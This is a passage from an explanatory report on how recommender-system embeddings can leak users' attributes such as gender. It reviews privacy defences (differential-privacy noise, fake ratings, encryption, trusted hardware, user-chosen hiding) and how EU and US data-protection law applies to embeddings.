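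The service could instead add noise once and keep sending the same noisy embedding, which reveals nothing further. This would suit an advertising system that sends an embedding with every bid request. Once Joan's tastes change, though, the service has to either keep sending an outdated embedding or release a new one.

Several partners raise the same problem. If each receives a copy with different noise, partners that compare notes can average them.

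### GERAI

GERAI's graph-based recommender takes about 20 features of each user as input, including gender, age, occupation and statistics such as the average rating. GERAI adds noise to these features before the user uploads them, then adds noise to the loss function during training.

In the first stage, the total budget of ε = 20 is too large to guarantee anything about the features as a whole, since e²⁰ is nearly 500 million. Zhang and colleagues split it equally among eight randomly chosen features, giving each 2.5, and set the others to zero. If the method picks gender, which it represents as (1, 0) for a woman and (0, 1) for a man, each 1 has a 50% chance of staying a 1 and each 0 has a 7.6% chance of becoming one. A woman's device sends (1, 0) about 46% of the time and a man's about 3.8% of the time, so receiving (1, 0) multiplies the odds that the user is a woman by about 12. The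 researchers used a large budget because, when they lowered the total to 0.5, the recommender could no longer learn what people liked.

The second stage has ε = 0.4, but this covers only one training example, consisting of a user, a film they rated and one they didn't. A user with 100 rated films contributes at least 100 examples, which would raise that user's total ε to 40 or more. The proof also treats the noisy loss as a single release, but the loss depends on embeddings that change at every training step, so the true ε may be higher still.

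GERAI protects users against an outsider who sees their histories and recommendations. It doesn't protect them against the company or a recipient of their embeddings. These are the results on MovieLens 100K with five recommendations per person:

| Noise | Gender, F1 | Age, F1 | Hit rate at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.697 | 36.5% |
| Loss only | 0.791 | 0.688 | 34.0% |
| Features only | 0.788 | 0.679 | 33.7% |
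| Both (GERAI) | 0.760 | 0.677 | 33.3% |

The recommendations get about 9% worse, and the attack on gender becomes much less successful. The F1 scores are probably equal to accuracies, because most of the scores for the paper's simpler attackers are multiples of 1/189, as accuracies would be if they were measured on a fifth of the 943 users. If so, always guessing "man" would score about 0.71, and GERAI removes roughly two thirds of the attack's advantage over that baseline.

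This may overstate the protection. The attacker also has the films each person rated, and its F1 is 0.81 even with ordinary matrix factorization, which doesn't use gender data. GERAI's lower score suggests that adding its recommendations to the attacker's input makes the histories less useful for inference, but an attacker could leave the recommendations out.

### Noise between companies

PriCDR lets a source company publish a disguised version of its rating table. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Private Knowledge Transfer for Privacy-Preserving Cross-Domain Recommendation*, set out to prevent the target company from telling whether a user has rated a particular item. The method works in three steps:

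1. Subtract average ratings from the table.
2. Break the table into patterns of taste, each with a strength σ, and raise every strength to √(σ² + w²). Weak patterns could give away a single rating, and this makes them stand out less.
3. Multiply each user's ratings by a random matrix, which turns thousands of item columns into a few hundred mixed numbers.

The target company trains an autoencoder on the result and aligns the user embeddings it learns with those from its own ratings.

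The guarantee covers a change to one rating. The paper calls one of its theorems "user-level", but that theorem also compares tables that differ in a single rating, so it doesn't cover all of a person's ratings. The method also doesn't hide who the customers are, because it assumes both companies have the same users.

In a transfer from Amazon's music section to its books, PriCDR reached a hit rate at 10 of 61.8%, compared with 58.8% for the best method with full access to the source's ratings and 43.1% for the best method without any transfer. The designs differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that adding noise leaves accuracy unharmed. In the same transfer, performance kept improving until ε reached 32, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee even for one rating. On data from Douban, a Chinese site for reviewing books, films and music, performance levelled off at ε = 2.

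The Douban result is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula for w. With 400 numbers per user, δ = 1/10,000 and ε = 2, w is about 2,950. In a table of a million positive ratings, no pattern can have a strength above 1,000, so every strength would fall between 2,950 and 3,120. That would erase nearly all the information about which tastes are common. Either the experiments used less noise than the formula requires, or the target company's recommender doesn't benefit much from that information.

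Chen and colleagues want the published table to preserve similarities between users, but they don't test attacks on it. An attribute classifier relies on the same similarities, so a partner with labelled users could train one on the mixed numbers without undoing the mixing.

P2M2-CDR, Wang and colleagues' system that combines reviews with ratings, adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to the user embeddings that two services exchange. The paper calls this local differential privacy but doesn't give an ε or limit the size of the embeddings, and without such a limit the noise provides no differential privacy guarantee. If every number in an embedding lay between −1 and 1, the noise would correspond to an ε of about 280 per number, or about 18,000 for an embedding of 64 numbers. Those figures are for a single exchange, and the services exchange embeddings repeatedly during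 training.

For Joan, noise of this size might turn (2, 0.5) into (2.01, 0.49), and the gender classifier would still give her an 82% probability of being a woman. The noise would matter more if the numbers in real embeddings are smaller, as they may be. Wang and colleagues don't test an attack, but the effect on recommendations suggests that the noise is mild. Across eight comparisons, removing it raised the hit rate at 10 by at most 2.9 percentage points, and in one case lowered the hit rate slightly.

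### Different noise for different parts of an update

In a federated recommender, each device can add noise to its model update before sending it. By attacking these updates, Zhang and colleagues found that some parts of the model leak more than others. They propose a defence called APM that gives each part its own amount of noise. APM clips every parameter to between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε, where ε ranges from 30 for the part that computes the user embedding to 60 for the item part.

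With a tenth of the users labelled, APM reduced the attacker's F1 for gender from 0.677 to 0.559 on MovieLens 100K and from 0.684 to 0.574 on MovieLens 1M. Using the strongest noise everywhere would protect users slightly better but costs far more accuracy:

| Noise | Hit rate at 20, MovieLens 100K | Hit rate at 20, MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest level everywhere | 10.5% | 5.4% |
| Strongest level everywhere | 6.7% | 4.3% |
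| APM | 10.3% | 5.3% |

How much APM protects users depends on the recommender. On MovieLens 1M, it cut the F1 score for inferring gender from 0.728 to 0.585 for LightGCN, a graph-based model, but only from 0.676 to 0.658 for a neural model. In both cases, the hit rate at 20 fell by just 0.2 points.

The noise here is of a type used in differential privacy, but it provides no meaningful guarantee. With a budget of 30, a single parameter can multiply the odds by about ten trillion. Two of the weight matrices in the user part have 8,192 parameters in total, so their budgets add up to about 246,000 for one upload. The experiments are the only evidence that the noise protects anyone, and like the test of FedAU2, they use only one update per person.

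### Fake ratings

A user or company can also hide gender by adding fake ratings. BlurMe, the system from the 2012 study that first inferred gender from MovieLens, does this without any formal guarantee. It trains a logistic regression to find the films most typical of each gender, then adds films typical of women to men's profiles and films typical of men to women's profiles.

Slokom applied BlurMe to every user in three datasets and attacked the altered data with classifiers trained on the original data. On MovieLens 1M, the AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.87 to 0.69 with 2% extra ratings, to 0.48 (about the same as guessing) with 5%, and to 0.22 with 10%. An attacker who noticed that the AUC was below 0.5 could reverse every prediction and reach 0.78.

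Too much obfuscation can make gender easier to infer than before. On the music dataset LastFM, a support vector machine had an AUC of 0.72 on the original data and 0.04 after BlurMe added 10% extra artists. Reversing the classifier's predictions turns 0.04 into 0.96, so Slokom aims for an AUC of 0.5 instead of the lowest possible score.

BlurMe also leaves traces because it adds the same few films to many users' profiles. Slokom's method, PerBlur, chooses films that are typical of the other gender but also popular among users with similar tastes. It stops adding a film once the film has twice its original number of ratings. A second version also removes films typical of the user's own gender, starting with the most revealing. With removal, 2% extra ratings lowered the AUC on MovieLens to 0.53, compared with 0.76 without removal.

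Slokom reports that recommenders trained on the altered profiles perform about as well as those trained on the originals, and argues that people can understand this protection more easily than a formal guarantee. For example, a man can see why adding "Gone with the Wind" to his profile would mislead a classifier. Being easy to understand is an advantage, but the test assumes the attacker has never seen an altered profile.

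A curious partner would train its classifier on the labelled users in the file it receives, whose embeddings already reflect the fake ratings. If men's profiles contain unusual combinations of films, the classifier can learn those combinations. The reversed scores show that fake ratings can themselves clearly reveal gender. Both methods also require each user's gender in advance, as do the defences that edit embeddings.

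### Why noisy scores don't hide the choice of films

The simplest way to add noise is to change the star ratings but not the list of rated films. This does very little to hide a user's gender, as Strucks's experiment and PrivNet's comparison showed, because the choice of films itself indicates gender.

To hide which films Joan has rated, the service would also have to add noise to the films she hasn't rated. Suppose it gives a yes-or-no answer for each of MovieLens's 3,706 films, randomizing each answer as the phones did at the start of this section, with ε = 1 per film. The profile of a user with 166 ratings would then contain about 121 real films and 952 false ones. At ε = 5 it would contain about 165 real films and only 24 false ones, but anyone who saw a film in the profile could be fairly confident that the user had rated it.

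Even the noisier profile may reveal gender. In the earlier example, 30% of women and 10% of men have rated a film, so finding it in someone's original profile triples the odds that the person is a woman. With ε = 1 per film, it appears in the profiles of 41% of women and 32% of men, so it raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3. But if a profile contains ten such films and the evidence from each is independent, the odds rise thirteenfold.

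## Encryption, access limits and data-protection law

Noise strong enough to hide Joan's gender from the bookshop also hides her taste in films. Encryption avoids this trade-off because it leaves every number exact and only controls who can read it. But the bookshop has to read something to recommend books to her, and encryption doesn't limit what the shop can infer from that.

### Matching customers without swapping lists

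Private set intersection lets the film service and the bookshop find the customers they share without showing each other the rest. In one common version, both companies use the same public formula, called a hash, to turn each email address into a number. Each company picks a secret exponent. They do all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime.

Suppose the prime is 23, Joan's address becomes 3, the film service's secret exponent is 4 and the bookshop's is 5. The film service calculates 3⁴ = 81, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 12. The bookshop raises 12 to the fifth power and gets a remainder of 18. The bookshop also calculates 3⁵ = 243 and sends the remainder, 13, which the film service raises to the fourth power, again getting 18. The results match because the order of the exponents doesn't matter, and the match shows the companies that they share this customer.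 An address that becomes 2 would end up as 6 and match nothing. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither company can work back to the other's addresses.

Swapping plain hashes is much weaker because anyone can compute them without a secret key. The bookshop could buy a long list of email addresses, hash them all and check which ones match the film service's customers.

Private set intersection protects only the matching step. The bookshop still learns that Joan uses the film service. If the film service then sends her embedding, (2, 0.5), the bookshop's classifier gives her an 82% probability of being a woman, the same as if the companies had swapped their lists openly. Some extended versions reveal only a total over the shared customers, such as how much they spent. The bookshop can use that total to measure whether an advertisement worked, but not to recommend books to Joan.

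### Training on encrypted ratings

In *Privacy-Preserving Matrix Factorization*, Nikolaenko, Ioannidis and colleagues (2013) showed that encryption can also hide ratings from the recommender that trains on them. Their design adds a helper company that must not collude with the recommender. Users submit encrypted ratings, and the helper prepares a garbled circuit, a scrambled version of the training procedure in which random keys stand for the zeros and ones. The recommender can run the circuit but can't read the values inside it. It learns the item embeddings at the end, but not the ratings or which films each person rated.

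Joan's phone can then calculate her embedding, (2, 0.5), from the item embeddings and her ratings. The embedding stays private until the phone or the film service shares it with someone else in readable form.

The item embeddings can also reveal something about Joan. Encrypted training is meant to produce the same result as ordinary training, so if only Joan has rated an obscure film, that film's embedding is still a multiple of hers.

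The method is also slow. Nikolaenko and colleagues tested it on about 10,000 ratings, and its running time grows as M log² M, where M is the number of ratings. MovieLens 1M has a hundred times as many ratings, so the method would take about 225 times as long on the same hardware.

### Computing inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read its contents. Before sending any data, a company can check a signed statement from the chip that identifies the program running inside. The film service could send Joan's embedding, the bookshop could send her purchases, and the program could return ten recommended books.

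This is much faster than a garbled circuit, but the companies have to trust the chip. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's version, SGX. The companies also have to agree on what the program may output, because if it returns Joan's embedding, the bookshop can still run its classifier on it.

### Answering questions instead of sending embeddings

The film service could instead keep Joan's embedding to itself and answer narrow questions about her. For example, the bookshop might submit twenty books and get back the three that suit her best. The companies would first need a model that relates tastes in films to tastes in books, which they could train on protected hardware.

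The protection depends on the form of the answers. Suppose the service returns exact scores, and the bookshop asks about two items with the embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the scores are 4 and 1, the bookshop can calculate that Joan's embedding is (2, 0.5). For an embedding of 32 numbers, 32 scores are enough if the items' embeddings are linearly independent. The bookshop can also infer gender without knowing the items' embeddings, by training a classifier on the scores.

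If the bookshop can supply its own item embeddings, it may need only one query to infer Joan's gender. Suppose it kept its gender classifier from an earlier transfer, with weights (1.2, −0.8) and constant −0.5. It submits (1.2, −0.8) as the embedding of a new book and gets a score of 2.0 for Joan. Adding the constant gives 1.5, which again means an 82% probability that Joan is a woman.

The film service should therefore choose the items itself, return rankings instead of scores and limit the number of questions. Rankings reveal less than scores but can still leak a little information, as Zhang and Liu's attack on recommendation lists showed.

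Another advantage of queries is that the film service can stop answering questions about Joan if she closes her account, whereas it can't retrieve an embedding that the bookshop has copied.

### Letting users choose what to hide

*User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack* (Hu and Song, 2024) describes UC-FedRec, a system that runs on users' devices and lets each user choose which attributes to hide. Users who don't mind revealing their gender help train a shared gender classifier. The devices of users who do mind adjust those users' embeddings until the classifier assigns equal probability to each gender.

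Unlike most of the earlier defences, this doesn't require Joan to state her gender, because her device aims for a prediction of 50% whatever her gender is. With the classifier above, the smallest change that achieves this moves her embedding from (2, 0.5) to about (1.13, 1.08). But her predicted ratings would then change from 4 to 2.3 for the thriller and from 1 to 2.2 for the romance. UC-FedRec therefore balances the 50% target against accurate recommendations.

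The table shows results on MovieLens 1M for two federated recommenders, one graph-based and one neural. In the main experiment, each user had a 30% chance of hiding each attribute. Early stopping means ending ordinary training sooner, which also reduces leakage. The hit rates come from ranking the withheld film among 50 others. The published table labels them NDCG, but the percentages in the text show that they are hit rates.

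| Recommender and defence | Gender, AUC | Seven age groups, accuracy | Hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based, none | 0.817 | 48.9% | 84.3% |
| Graph-based, early stopping | 0.787 | 36.4% | 79.4% |
| Graph-based, UC-FedRec | 0.631 | 28.3% | 78.3% |
| Neural, none | 0.755 | 35.8% | 78.4% |
| Neural, early stopping | 0.653 | 28.4% | 74.2% |
| Neural, UC-FedRec | 0.602 | 21.2% | 73.4% |

UC-FedRec protects gender better than early stopping does, for a similar loss of recommendation quality. The age results are harder to interpret because the attacker scores 28.3%, while always guessing the most common age group would be right for about 34.7% of users. The attacker could score this low if it was trained on people who hadn't hidden their age, but Hu and Song don't say who was in its training data. A partner that knew the ages of some people who had hidden them might do better.

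Joan's protection also depends on whether other people disclose their attributes. At a gender AUC of about 0.56, the hit rate was 75% when users hid 30% of their attributes but only 63% when they hid everything, because there were no disclosed attributes left to train the classifiers properly. Users in this experiment chose at random what to hide. If women hid their gender more often than men, hiding it would itself be evidence of gender.

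Users who change their mind later can ask the server to adjust their embedding without retraining the recommender. In a test with 20% of users, this cut the accuracy of age inference from 38.7% to 29.1% and the hit rate from 82.9% to 76.8%.

### When an embedding is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the company or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) starts from these two texts in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models.

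A file that lists embeddings next to email addresses is almost certainly personal data. This is less clear if the film service has replaced the addresses with random codes and kept the key, a process the GDPR calls pseudonymisation.

The leading case is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, asked the bank's shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the agency could link to a name.

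The Court held that the comments were still personal data for the agency, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte couldn't undo the pseudonymisation or identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking with other data. A means of identification doesn't count if the risk of identification is insignificant, for example because the law prohibits using that means or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

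None of this concerned embeddings, so applying it to them is interpretation. The bookshop seems much less likely than Deloitte to meet the conditions. To recommend books to Joan, it has to know which embedding is hers, so a file it can use for this will usually identify her. Pseudonymisation is more promising if the bookshop only wants to study its customers as a group. Even then, if it has the film embeddings and knows a few of Joan's ratings, it may be able to find her row. The film service could prohibit this by contract, but the judgment refers to prohibition by law, and it is unclear how much a contract would count.

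The judgment also means that if the bookshop passes the file to a data broker who can identify people, the file is personal data for that transfer and for the broker. The sender also has to tell people in advance who will receive their data. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that this duty applies even if the recipient can't identify anyone. By the same reasoning, the film service would have to tell Joan about the bookshop when it collects her ratings.

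In advertising, whether an embedding is personal data probably depends on what accompanies it. The judgment cites earlier cases in which apparently impersonal data related to an identifiable person because a company could legally obtain the missing information from someone else. An Agentic Audiences embedding would therefore probably be personal data for a bidder that recognises an identifier sent with it. Without such an identifier, the embedding's status is less certain.

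### The proposed change and the US position

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, data would not necessarily have been personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected.

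On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states announced their negotiating position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that they kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin. In mid-November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. The current definition therefore remains in force, but the final text could differ from the member states' version.

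In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff argued in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) that a hash can identify and track a person even if nobody can read the original email address. In 2023, the Commission had accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of sharing clients' hashed email addresses with Facebook, which could match them to its own users. A match revealed that the person had sought therapy. The guidance concerns identifiers, not embeddings, but it implies that hashing the email address attached to an embedding doesn't make the embedding anonymous.

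### Sensitive facts that someone could infer

The GDPR lets companies process sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, only under specific exceptions. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the Court considered a Lithuanian rule under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. The Court held that publishing data from which readers could indirectly learn someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data.

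Gender and age, the attributes researchers test most often, aren't on the list of specially protected data. Political opinions are, but when Bhagat and colleagues predicted party from people's ratings of television shows, they were still wrong about many of them. It is not settled whether data that supports only such an uncertain inference is protected. A partner's name often leaves little doubt about someone's sexual orientation, while an embedding may only raise the probability of an attribute from 5% to 10%. Counting any such change would make almost all data about behaviour sensitive, but requiring near-certainty would let a company build a fairly accurate classifier for sexual orientation from data that had no special protection.

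The EDPB also cites a 2023 ruling against Meta. Under that ruling, when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. A regulator could argue that the same rule applies to an embedding, because it mixes everything it encodes. But the ruling was about separate items of data at the time of collection, so applying it to a single list of numbers would extend it.

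### When a recommender is anonymous

A company may share a trained model instead of a file about its customers. In an opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejects the view that such models are always anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in their parameters. Authorities have to decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must carry an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, or obtain such data through queries. The opinion guides national authorities but doesn't bind the courts.

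Under the opinion, a model designed to provide information about the people in its training data, such as one trained to mimic one person's voice, can't be anonymous. A matrix factorization model with a separate embedding for each customer seems to belong in the same category, although the opinion doesn't discuss recommenders. The status of item embeddings on their own is less clear, because what they reveal about one person depends on how many others rated the item.

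### Attack results as evidence

These legal tests depend partly on facts that experiments can measure, but different attacks measure different facts. For example, inferring gender from an unnamed embedding with 75% balanced accuracy doesn't identify the embedding's owner.

| Attack | Legal question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Finding a known person's row in an unnamed file | Can the recipient identify people? |
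| Inferring politics, health or sexual orientation | Does the embedding indirectly reveal sensitive facts? |
| Membership inference and recovering ratings from a model | Is the model anonymous? |

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a researcher can identify customers with ordinary hardware and data the bookshop already has, it is hard to argue that the risk is insignificant. A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work, and another may still work. For example, new classifiers have recovered attributes that adversarial training had apparently removed.

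Average accuracy can be misleading here too. An attacker who tries to match 10,000 unnamed embeddings to known people and gets only 50 right has a success rate of 0.5%. But if the attacker can tell which 50 matches are reliable, as Narayanan and Shmatikov could with the Netflix records, those 50 people are identifiable. The Court has not set a percentage below which a risk is insignificant, so a company would do better to report how many people an attacker could identify with confidence, and how much effort it would take.

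The test should also give the attacker whatever the real recipient has, including its customer records. Because the law takes account of new technology, a test done in the year of the transfer may not be enough if the bookshop keeps the file for ten years.
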